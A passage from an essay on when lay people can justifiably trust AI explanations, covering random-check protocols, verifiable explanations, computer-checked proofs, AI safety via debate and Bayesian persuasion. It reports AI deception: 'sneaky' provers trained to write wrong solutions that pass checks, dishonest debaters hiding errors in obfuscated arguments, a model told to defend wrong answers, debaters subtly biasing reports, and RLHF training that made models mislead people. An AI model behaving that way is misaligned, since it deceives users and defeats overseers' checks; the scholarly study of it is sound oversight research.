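|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.8% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 88.6% |

Someone who wants at most a 5% risk of accepting a wrong product and at least a 90% chance of accepting a correct one should do exactly five checks. Zhang and colleagues calculate that for grids of 20 rows and 20 columns, five checks take 11,700 multiplications and additions, compared with 15,600 for multiplying the grids directly. The saving is modest at this size but grows with larger grids. Short checks may also be easier to do without a mistake, although Zhang and colleagues assumed the error rates in their comparison rather than measuring them.

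Even if a false product has only a 3.5% chance of being accepted, most accepted products could be false if the model is rarely right. If only one in every hundred products it supplied were correct, nearly four in five of the accepted ones could be wrong. The person therefore needs some idea of how often the model is right, although a rough estimate will do if the checks are strong enough.

### Where random checks find too little

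Freivalds' test is powerful because a single wrong number affects half of the possible questions. Errors in a schedule are easier to miss. If a schedule breaks one of 20 requirements, a single random check misses the conflict 95% of the time. An organiser who never made mistakes would need 59 random checks to bring the risk of missing it below 5%. One who performed each check correctly 98% of the time would need 60, and the protocol would then guarantee only about a 30% chance of accepting a good schedule. Checking all 20 requirements once would be much better.

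Longer lists make this worse. With 100 requirements and an organiser who performs 90% of checks correctly, Zhang and colleagues find that acceptance takes 332 passes. The protocol also lets the organiser follow up anything that seems odd, as long as each round has a fixed chance of a random check instead. If that chance is one in five, acceptance takes 1,663 passes. Following up suspicions might find a conflict sooner, but this isn't guaranteed, because the model's answers may steer the organiser away from the problem.

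The patient is in a worse position than the organiser, who has a complete list of things to check. A false diagnosis could pass every check the patient can carry out. The patient can confirm that the haemoglobin figure is below the printed range, but it may be just as low in someone with thalassaemia trait. Since a wrong diagnosis would nearly always pass that check, passing it is almost no evidence for iron deficiency.

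### Simulations without people

It is still unknown whether people could carry out such reviews reliably. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one language model questioned another about its answer, with no human taking part. They used 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, and 513 from the harder Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows the share of right and wrong initial answers that the questioning model accepted without the other model changing them.

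| Test | Answering model | Questioning model | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% | 14.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 54.2% | 4.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 32.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% | 36.9% |

In a third pairing on GPQA Diamond, the answering model made only eight mistakes, too few to give a useful rate. The researchers also told Sonnet 4.6 to deliberately defend wrong answers. Haiku 4.5 accepted 6.1% of these, or 9.1% when they also told Sonnet that it faced a smaller model and had to keep its defence convincing.

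These simulations resemble PET more than an interactive proof. The questioning model chose its own challenges and stopped when it was satisfied, without a list of requirements or an evidence threshold. On GPQA Diamond, its satisfaction was a useful sign that an answer was right, but on the harder test Haiku 4.5 accepted wrong answers at least as readily as right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may have challenged only the claims it partly understood. A patient who asks about blood tests is also likely to challenge only the claims they partly understand.

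### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the AI's answer. Suppose a system says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the system or solve the maze. If the system draws the route, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

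Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, an explanation that people can verify is useful even if it does not reflect how the system reached its answer. If the patient can check the explanation, this removes one of the patient's worries, that the medical argument might have nothing to do with how the model arrived at the diagnosis.

To support their claim, Fok and Weld compare 29 tasks from earlier experiments to see when a person and an AI together did better than either alone. This happened in all five tasks where the explanation let people verify the answer. It happened in three of the other 24, and in those three tasks people working with the AI also did better than either alone when they saw only its answer and confidence. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the studies' results were already public when they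 did so.

A variation on the maze is closer to the patient's problem. Suppose the maze has three exits, and the system names the nearest one and draws the route to it. The person can see that the route works but not that the other exits are further away. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would not help, but that showing the shortest routes to all three exits would. Similarly, the argument about small red cells shows that iron deficiency fits the results, but not that it fits them better than thalassaemia trait does. Anyone can compare the lengths of three routes, but the patient would need medical knowledge to compare the diagnoses, even if the system set out the case for each one.

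Later experiments broadly support the claim. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 students to judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. The study was small, and students who could already check most of the answers had little to gain. In larger tests with language models as judges, justifications from the most accurate of seven models tended to be among the least helpful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

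Zhu and colleagues then tried to improve the justifications. Simplifying the language or adding expressions of doubt did not consistently help. Adding outside information did consistently help, such as disagreements with other attempts at the same mathematics problem, or a stronger model's verdict on each factual claim. This fits Fok and Weld's view, since a clearer version of the same argument gives the reader nothing new to check it against. But a lay person who relies on the stronger model's verdicts has to trust that model.

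People can also check an answer against passages from its source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to judge answers taken from news articles. Those who saw relevant passages caught more of the errors than those who saw an AI explanation. But passages help only if people read them, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that few people inspect the evidence behind the sources they receive.

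### Training models to give checkable answers

Developers can also train models to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a small verifier model to predict whether solutions were correct. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that it accepted. As training went on, people working under time pressure judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately.

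The first result suggests that checks designed for a small model can also help people. But in the second, the same procedure produced wrong solutions that people found harder to catch. A user who receives a clear solution does not know which kind of training produced it.

Training for clarity can also make answers less accurate. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) try to avoid this by leaving the problem-solving model unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solution in a checkable form. They have not yet measured whether people find the rewritten solutions easier to check.

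### Computer-checked proofs

In mathematics, a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, can check whether every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the rules. Writing such proofs used to be extremely tedious, but AI systems now produce them along with new results. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) notes that OpenAI published a Lean proof together with its ordinary proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

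Some AI results are easy to check even without such a program. The Jacobian conjecture concerned polynomial maps, which turn one set of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. It held that if a certain quantity calculated from such a map, its Jacobian determinant, is a constant other than zero, then the map can be reversed, so that no two inputs give the same output. In July 2026 mathematicians announced a counterexample found with the AI model Claude Fable. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes out the map, whose determinant is −2, and gives three inputs that all produce (−1/4, 0, 0):

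- (0, 0, −1/4)
- (1, −3/2, 13/2)
- (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification". Anyone who remembers school algebra can put the three inputs into the formula and confirm that the outputs match. Confirming the determinant takes some calculus or a computer algebra program. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also checked the map in Isabelle. A lay person who did the arithmetic would still have to trust mathematicians about what the conjecture was and why it mattered.

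At first, the counterexample came without an explanation of why it worked. Tao describes how unlikely it looks, since about 1,300 coefficients must all cancel, and then explains geometrically where the map comes from. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, explain part of the map's form but not its coefficients. Mathematicians were justified in accepting the counterexample before they understood why it worked. The patient has the opposite problem, an explanation that is easy to follow but hard to check.

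A lay person has to take more on trust when a proof is long. The Fourier transform breaks a signal into its frequencies, and the standard method since 1965 needs about N log N operations for N samples. In November 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the minimum, in the usual theoretical model, is about N times the square root of log N, and a version that the proof-checking program Lean can check. Maier (2026) reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that a blogger rebuilt the Lean version on an Apple computer within a day. The build took about four hours and showed no gaps or added assumptions, and the checker correctly rejected a deliberately altered version of the theorem.

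A lay person could in principle repeat the build, but would still have to trust the people who wrote Lean and whoever confirms that the formal statement expresses the claim in the headline. Maier finds that the formal statements match the paper, but the Lean proof does not cover a consequence about multiplying polynomials. Maier's companion article, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes another result from the same release whose computer-checked proof is only partial. Someone who hears that a result "comes with a Lean proof" therefore needs to know which parts of it the proof covers.

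Lean also does not check what people conclude from the theorem, so a reader can draw a false conclusion from a correct proof. Existing devices will keep using the old method, but a reader might expect phones and medical scanners to become much faster. Maier explains that the theoretical model ignores the time it takes to move data, and that even a perfect program could save at most a factor of four or five on a million samples.

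Specialists rely on these programs too. Henry Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* discusses OpenAI's proof of a result that Yuen had wanted to prove since 2016. Yuen presumes the proof is correct because a Lean version is said to exist, and expects to need time to digest it. Unlike a lay person, Yuen can tell whether the theorem is the one mathematicians wanted.

### Claims with no checkable part

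Many questions people ask AI systems have answers that a lay person cannot test, even in part. Zhang and colleagues' guarantees exclude contested judgements, creative work and questions whose evidence is unavailable. Fok and Weld add predictions of human behaviour to these cases. A system may explain why a prisoner is likely to reoffend, but no explanation can let a judge verify the prediction in advance, because the outcome depends partly on events that have not happened yet.

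In its strictest form, the view would require a lay person to suspend belief about all such claims and many others. The patient could ask for a blood test for iron, which would be much better evidence than the system's argument, but they would have to take the laboratory's word for the result. If only the patient's own checks counted, even a positive result would not justify believing the diagnosis. Hardwig argues that people who insist on working everything out alone end up with worse beliefs, which is a good reason to reject this version.

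On a more moderate version of this view, a lay person should use whatever strong checks are available and rely on other evidence for the rest. For a prediction, that evidence can include the system's record, since someone can count how many of its earlier predictions came true. But if a patient asks whether they would have felt less tired last year had they taken iron tablets, nobody can observe the answer, so nobody can record how often the system is right about such questions.

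## The view that a debate between explainers can justify the listener's verdict

A patient who has never heard of thalassaemia trait will not ask whether an AI system has ruled it out, but a second AI system could raise the question. AI safety researchers have turned this idea into a procedure called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than either of them. They hope it will help people supervise systems more capable than themselves, a problem called scalable oversight. If debate works as intended, a lay person could reach a justified verdict on a very long argument after checking only a small part of it.

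### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Developers train each system to win, which it can do only if the other loses.

In one example, two systems debate whether the judge should go on holiday to Alaska or Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge may think the matter is settled. The system arguing for Alaska then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and its opponent replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one system gives up because it no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. A satisfied judge still has to hear what the other side can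 say, whereas in PET an explanation has succeeded once the listener has no doubts left.

The full case for either destination would be a huge tree of points and replies. The judge sees only one path through it, because each system picks the reply it estimates is most likely to win. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur cannot evaluate the moves but can see who won, and the winner is probably the better player.

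The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experience can show whether this is true in a given setting. It seems plausible for parts of the patient's case. If one system says that the patient's iron is low, the other can reply that the laboratory sheet contains no iron measurement, and the patient can check the sheet. The patient can settle this dispute directly, whereas the lay person in Goldman's contest between experts treats dialectical superiority as a sign of expertise. The patient would learn that one system had made a claim without evidence, but still not know which condition they have.

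### What debate could decide in theory

Irving and colleagues support the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They also assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The questions that the judge can then decide depend on how many statements the debaters make:

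| Statements | What the judge has to do | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answer the question alone | P |
| One | Check a proposed solution | NP |
| Two | Check a solution against an objection | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | Check the end of a long exchange | PSPACE |

Checking a completed sudoku is much easier than filling one in, which illustrates the difference between P and NP. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

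Irving and colleagues use the PSPACE analogy to argue that a weak judge need not limit what a strong system can learn to do, as long as a second strong system criticises it. They do not expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Finding one wrong step in 1,024

Suppose an AI system, the proposer, claims that an account holds £5,310 after 1,024 payments in and out. The judge has a list of the payments but no time to add them up. A second system, the critic, has added them up and knows that the total is wrong. They can settle the dispute as follows:

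1. The proposer states the balance after payment 512.
2. If that balance is wrong, there is an error in the first half of the list. If it is right, there must be an error in the second half. The critic picks a half that contains an error.
3. The proposer states the balance at the middle of that half, and the critic picks again.
4. After ten rounds, only one payment remains. The proposer has committed itself to a balance before it and a balance after it, and the judge checks whether the two differ by the right amount.

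The judge does one small sum instead of 1,024. A proposer that told the truth throughout would pass the check whichever halves the critic picked. Irving and colleagues describe the same method for counting the primes below some enormous number, where the judge only has to add, subtract and test a single number at the end.

### When the verdict is evidence

If the last step is wrong, the judge can see directly that the proposer's account contains an error. If it is right, the judge has confirmed one payment and has to infer that the other 1,023 are correct. That inference is good only if the critic would have led the judge to an error had there been one.

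The likelihood ratio measures how good it is. This is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A true total always passes the check. If a false total contains a single error, its chance of passing depends on how often the critic picks the right half:

| Critic picks the right half | False total passes | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
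| 99% of the time | 9.6% | 10.5 |
| 90% of the time | 65.1% | 1.5 |
| 50% of the time | 99.9% | 1.0 |

Even if a critic is right nine times out of ten in each round, its failure to find an error is very weak evidence that there is none, because it has to be right ten times in a row to find one. If the critic is only guessing, the verdict is almost worthless. In each case, the judge would see the same kind of exchange, ending in a correct step.

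The critic also has to be trying to find the error. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects that it may be unrealistic to assume, as debate does, two equally able systems, one of which is truthful. The paper studies proofs by a single system instead. Debaters may also learn to exploit judges' systematic errors, as Voudouris warns in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*.

An externalist can say that the judge's belief is justified if honest argument in fact tends to win debates of this kind. An internalist will want the judge to have some reason to think it does. The externalist answer may be right about justification, but it gives a judge no way to decide whether to rely on a particular verdict.

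A judge could look for such a reason in mathematical proofs about debate. But these proofs make assumptions about the debaters, and the judge would need grounds for thinking that the actual systems satisfy them. Experiments could also provide a reason, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the results so far as mixed. The most useful record would show how often this critic finds errors that researchers have planted in similar arguments. The lay person therefore still needs a track record when there is a debate, but the relevant record now includes the critic's.

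In a comment on Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Wei Dai asked how anyone could test an assumed error rate for human judges when nobody knows the right answers to many of the questions they judge.

The patient may never see a debate. Irving and colleagues designed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems, and a trained system can state its answer without one. A patient who uses such a system must again trust that it is reliable, but has an added reason to do so, because training rewarded answers that could survive criticism.

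### Errors that neither side can find

The critic in the account example knew which half to pick because it had done the sum itself. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that critics of real arguments often don't know which part to pick. They and their colleagues ran debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even when both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

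They illustrate it with an example from logic. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater takes an unrelated statement A that neither side knows to be true or false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, because the conditional is false if A is true, and "A" is false otherwise. The debater can split each assertion again in a similar way. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 statements, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which.

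The critic can now only guess at each split, so it has one chance in 1,024 of leading the judge to the false statement. It would take more than 3,000 debates, each with fresh guesses, to have a 95% chance of exposing that statement. Examining all 1,024 statements would be quicker, if someone could settle each of them. But 40 splits would produce about a trillion statements, too many for anyone to examine.

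The judge cannot reject every argument that the critic says contains an unfindable error, because a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument. Whether the argument is flawed or sound, one debater says that an error is unlikely, the other says that there is probably one somewhere, and nearly every step that anyone checks is right.

Barnes and Christiano also discuss a case in which the judge might be able to tell a sound argument from an obfuscated one. Quick tests can show that a very large number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that such a number has no factors below some value and none above it, and the critic would know that one of these claims is false but not which. The judge might learn that factors are extremely hard to find, so the critic's failure to name one is only weak evidence that there are none, and that an error in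 the proof that the test works would be much easier to find. Barnes and Christiano found no similar way to tell the two kinds of argument apart in their physics debates.

Barnes and Christiano's explanation raises a particular problem for lay people, because an expert can be justifiably confident of many things that they could not prove to a lay person step by step in a reasonable time. A haematologist who has seen thousands of blood samples may recognise iron deficiency at once. An argument for the same conclusion in steps the patient can follow might be very long, and experience might not help the haematologist find a mistake in it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust such arguments only when random checks would find an error, either because the argument is short or because it would take many errors to overturn its conclusion.

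### Writing out the whole argument

One response is to make the proposer write out every step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that debate can then work even if the honest side has limited computing power and the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, the proposer writes down all 1,024 steps, the critic reads them and names one it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The critic no longer has to guess, because it can examine every step itself. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is.

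Human judgments vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a version in which the proposer predicts how people would judge. In their example, a system reviews studies of caffeine and learning, and leaves one out because it has a clear methodological flaw. The proposer predicts a 75% chance that a person would agree about the flaw. If the critic objects, human raters look at the study, and the proposer wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. This version works well only if small changes in individual judgments cannot add up to a large change in the conclusion. The more sensitive the conclusion is to such changes, the more raters the debate needs.

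The main limitation is that someone must be able to write out the argument in steps that people could in principle check, which is feasible for 1,024 steps but not for a trillion. The debaters must also be able to predict human judgments accurately, and the paper does not resolve what happens if human judges are wrong about some steps.

### How little the judge has to read

A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (0s and 1s) that a judge must read, from the debate and the original question, to reach the right verdict every time. For a computation of 1,024 elementary logical operations, 13 bits are enough. The critic uses ten of them to give the number of the faulty operation, and the other three are the operation's claimed result and its two inputs.

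Each doubling of the computation adds only one bit to what the judge must read. More generally, for every problem that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of about 20 bits for a question a million bits long. They also prove that the judge cannot do much better when the answer depends on every bit of the question, because the judge must then read at least about as many bits as the logarithm of the question's length.

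These figures show that the judge's reading time need not be an obstacle. But they assume all-powerful debaters, so they don't cover errors that neither side can find. The paper leaves open whether they hold for debaters with limited computing power. A bit is also much simpler than most things people have to judge. Deciding whether a medical study has a serious flaw could take an afternoon.

### Making the proposer find the error

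*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers another response to obfuscated arguments, which changes who has to find the error. In each round, one debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and predicts whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and the rounds repeat until they reach a subclaim simple enough for a person to judge. The prover earns points when the estimator's later probabilities or the final human judgment show that its prediction was correct.

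Suppose the prover splits a false claim in two for ten rounds and neither side knows where the error is. The estimator can say that each half has an even chance of containing it, then that each quarter has one chance in four, and so on. After ten rounds, it gives the remaining step one chance in 1,024 of being false. The step will almost certainly be true, in which case the estimate is off by only 1/1,024 and the prover gains very little. The estimator can also safely give the original claim a low probability, so it wins if neither side can find the error.

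The drawback is that an honest prover can lose with a sound argument. The estimator can treat every step of a sound 1,024-step argument as slightly doubtful, and the prover cannot show that any one of these small doubts is badly wrong. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the prover's argument to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is fairly small.

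They give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, someone would have to overturn a quarter of those to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4. In an argument with 1,024 steps that must all be right, a single error is enough to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 1,024. The protocol rejects such arguments whether they are true or false. An honest estimator can still defeat an unstable false argument, so the stability requirement makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

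The result also holds only on average over many questions, while the patient is asking one. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists but gives no practical way to build it, because the construction requires the right answers. Developers would have to hope that training finds one. An earlier version of the paper also defined stability wrongly, which introduced an error into its main theorem. The 2026 revision corrects the error, but a judge who had relied on the original theorem would have had a faulty reason for trusting the procedure.

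### Arguments that depend on every step

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the stability requirement but removes the restriction to averages. In its protocol, the critic can either show that the proposer's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the proposer loses, or pick one subclaim at random for further debate. Honest play is the best strategy for both sides on every question, whatever the other side does.

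Suppose the proposer says that 66 of the 99 papers on a subject support a claim, and that the claim is true if most of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the proposer has misreported at least 17 of the 66. A critic who checks one of the 66 at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false report, and a critic who checks 11 has a better than 95% chance of finding at least one. If the proposer instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single false report could reverse the result, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it. The new rules allow the critic to reject that argument as too sensitive.

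The critic has a much easier task than in the original proposal because it only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the reports, not know which reports are false.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only collect human judgments and has no information about how people reach them. If a claim is repeatedly split in two for ten rounds and every part must be true, the critic and judge together need about 1,024 judgments, including the critic's predictions of what people would say. Checking every step would take no more judgments than that. Mathematical proofs usually have this structure, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might one day supply computer-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for the rest.

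The argument for the patient's diagnosis could have either structure. An argument that cites many separate signs of iron deficiency might still hold if it is wrong about one or two of them, but one that relies on ruling out every alternative fails if a single alternative remains.

### A correct verdict and a misleading picture

Even if a debate gives the right verdict, the judge may come to believe something false. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater wins with true evidence that it is, but chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The debaters never discuss that suggestion, and the verdict gives the judge no reason to believe it.

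Something similar could happen to the patient. A system might win the debate by correctly arguing for iron deficiency while mentioning several true facts about the patient's diet. The patient would then be right about the deficiency but might also conclude that their diet caused it, when the real cause is internal bleeding.

Barnes and Christiano had noticed a related problem in their own debates, where a dishonest debater could make only true statements that together implied something misleading. They let the opponent challenge the implication by debating which answer the statements supported. This protects the verdict, but it gives the opponent no reason to correct a false impression unrelated to the question.

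Holland and colleagues analyse the problem with a mathematical model of doubly-efficient debate. The debater reports a probability at each step, and the opponent can successfully object only if a report is clearly inaccurate. The debater can therefore shift all its reports slightly in a direction that depends on some hidden matter the debate is not about. Each shift is too small to challenge and hardly affects the debater's chance of winning, but together the reports reveal more about the hidden matter as the debate goes on. The model measures how much information the debate carries, but does not show that a human judge would notice it or be misled. It supports the narrower point that even when the reports are accurate and the verdict is correct, a debater has considerable freedom over what else it communicates.

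As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues also let the opponent challenge a small bias that persists over many rounds. Examining 100 rounds together can expose a bias roughly ten times smaller than examining one round can, but it takes the judge more work. The remedy is designed for biased probabilities, and it is less clear how it would help the patient, who might be misled by which true facts a system mentions.

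## What being convinced proves when the explainer aims to convince

In a debate, a second AI system can expose a bad argument, but a lay person usually hears one explanation from one system. Its developers may have trained that system partly on whether people approve of its answers. PET allows satisfaction with an explanation to justify a belief, while Zhang and colleagues' protocol gives satisfaction no weight. How strongly satisfaction supports a belief depends on how often the listener is convinced of true claims and how often of false ones.

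### How much being convinced should change a belief

The patient can treat being convinced by the explanation as evidence, like the verdict of a debate. Multiplying the odds before the explanation by the likelihood ratio of this evidence gives the odds afterwards.

Suppose the patient starts out thinking there is a 50% chance they have iron deficiency, and that explanations like this one convince them 90% of the time when the claim is true and 30% of the time when it is false. Out of 100 true claims and 100 false ones, 90 true and 30 false claims would convince the patient. Three-quarters of the convincing claims are true, so a convinced patient should raise their estimate to 75%. If further training raises the two rates to 98% and 90%, 98 true and 90 false claims would be convincing, and the estimate should rise only to about 52%.

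| True claims that convince | False claims that convince | Likelihood ratio | Belief if convinced | Belief if not convinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 3.0 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 98% | 90% | 1.1 | 52% | 17% |
| 98% | 30% | 3.3 | 77% | 3% |
| 20% | 2% | 10.0 | 91% | 45% |

If training makes only the true claims more convincing, so that the patient is convinced of 98% of true claims and 30% of false ones, being convinced becomes slightly better evidence than before. Aiming to persuade therefore does this kind of harm only when it lowers the ratio between these two rates. An explainer that convinces the patient of only 20% of true claims and 2% of false ones has a higher ratio than any of the others, so being convinced by it is better evidence, though this happens rarely.

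Being convinced may feel the same in every case, so the patient cannot tell from that feeling which figures apply. Leefmann and Lesle's skilled liar, who can remove every doubt about anything, would have a ratio of exactly 1.

Training on human approval could widen or narrow the gap between how often people accept true claims and how often they accept false ones. Developers commonly collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict the ratings, and then train the first to score well on those predictions. This should favour true claims where raters catch most errors, but where they cannot check the answers, a convincing wrong answer can be rated as highly as a convincing right one. The gap can narrow in practice. In one experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), such training raised the share of wrong answers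 that people accepted from 41.0% to 65.1% while barely improving accuracy.

dkl9 (2023) points out in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that making a convincing argument takes work, and that for many false claims an arguer with ordinary resources cannot do it. A convincing argument is therefore some evidence for its claim, even if the arguer chose the conclusion in advance. But this depends on the arguer's resources, and the evidence weakens as an AI system gets better at arguing for any claim, true or false.

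### Separating the record from the explanation

A patient can have good reason to believe a very persuasive system. Suppose the patient knows that 95% of the diagnoses it argues for are true. Before reading the explanation, the patient should be 95% confident, which is odds of 19 to 1. If the system convinces the patient of 98% of true diagnoses and 90% of false ones, being convinced raises this confidence only to 95.4%. The patient's high confidence is warranted, but nearly all of it comes from the system's record. With the original figures of 90% and 30%, being convinced would have raised the patient's confidence to 98.3%.

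The explanation might be more useful if it failed to convince. Suppose a patient is 95% confident in a claim, and the system explaining it convinces people of 98% of true claims and 90% of false ones. If the patient finds the explanation unconvincing, their confidence should fall to 79%, because false claims fail to convince five times as often as true ones.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* helps to explain how an AI system can have a good record and still give a nearly worthless argument. The essay describes two people who give verdicts on which of two boxes contains a diamond. The first examines the signs on the boxes and then writes down a probability. The second, hired by the owner of one box, starts with the conclusion and then looks for arguments. The first person's verdict depends on the boxes, while the second's is evidence only of which owner paid more.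 An AI system may choose a diagnosis from the blood values, as the first person would, and then write whatever argument users find most convincing, as the second would. Its record measures how well it chooses diagnoses, and the likelihood ratio measures what its argument adds.

The patient's record of the system's accuracy also has to come from something other than its explanations, such as later blood tests or specialists' scores. People often judge a system by whether its past answers made sense to them. But with the 98% and 90% figures, a system that is right 95% of the time would convince the patient about 98 times in a hundred, and one that is right half the time would do so 94 times, so a patient who counted convincing answers could hardly tell them apart.

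### The prosecutor and the rational judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a persuader can persuade even a listener who reasons perfectly and knows exactly what the persuader is doing. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge cares equally about the two kinds of mistake, so she convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least 50%.

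The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to order and whom to question, but by law must report the full outcome. If there is no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30 defendants in every hundred. The prosecutor can double that figure by designing a less accurate investigation:

1. All 30 guilty defendants get an incriminating result.
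2. So do three-sevenths of the 70 innocent defendants, which is another 30 people. The other 40 get a clearing result.
3. After a clearing result, the judge is certain of innocence and acquits.
4. After an incriminating result, the judge reasons that 30 of the 60 people who get one are guilty. The probability of guilt is exactly 50%, so the judge convicts.

The judge convicts 60 of every 100 defendants, despite knowing that 70 of every 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions. The prosecutor cannot raise the conviction rate any further. If one more innocent defendant per 100 got an incriminating result, only 30 of the 61 defendants with that result would be guilty, which is just under half, and the judge would acquit everyone.

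If the judge is rational, the only limit on the prosecutor is that the judge's beliefs must average to the starting 30%. Here the judge is 50% confident of guilt in 60% of cases and 0% confident in the other 40%, which averages 30%. The prosecutor gains because incriminating results turn acquittals into convictions, while clearing results lose no convictions, since the judge would have acquitted those defendants anyway.

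The judge's beliefs are fully justified, because half of the people who get incriminating results are guilty and the judge gives each of them an even chance of being guilty. But the investigation has not made the judge's verdicts more accurate. The judge gets 70 in every hundred right, 30 convictions and 40 acquittals, and would have got the same number right by acquitting everyone without hearing any evidence.

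Optimised persuasion can therefore change what a careful listener does by supplying just enough evidence, without giving them any unjustified beliefs. A patient who would take iron tablets given a 50% chance of deficiency could be in the judge's position if the system's training rewarded it whenever users took its advice. The patient would be justified in being 50% confident that they were short of iron, but not in believing it outright. Requiring more confidence before acting gives some protection. If the judge convicted only at 90% confidence, the prosecutor could get about 33 convictions in every hundred cases, and only about three of those convicted would be innocent.

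*Bayesian persuasion*, a forum post by the economist Tadepalli, applies Kamenica and Gentzkow's model to persuasive AI. The model requires defining every possible state of the world, which Tadepalli expects would be practically impossible in most cases. It is still useful as an upper limit on what a persuader can gain, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader facing a rational listener never gains more under other forms of communication than under their model, including forms that let the persuader hide or distort results.

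Being able to hide results can even hurt the persuader. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a persuader who announces one experiment and can then secretly run more and report only some of the results. If the persuader would be tempted to do this, and the listener is unsure enough about how many extra experiments the persuader can run, the persuader cannot do as well as one without this option.

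### A listener who does not know the design

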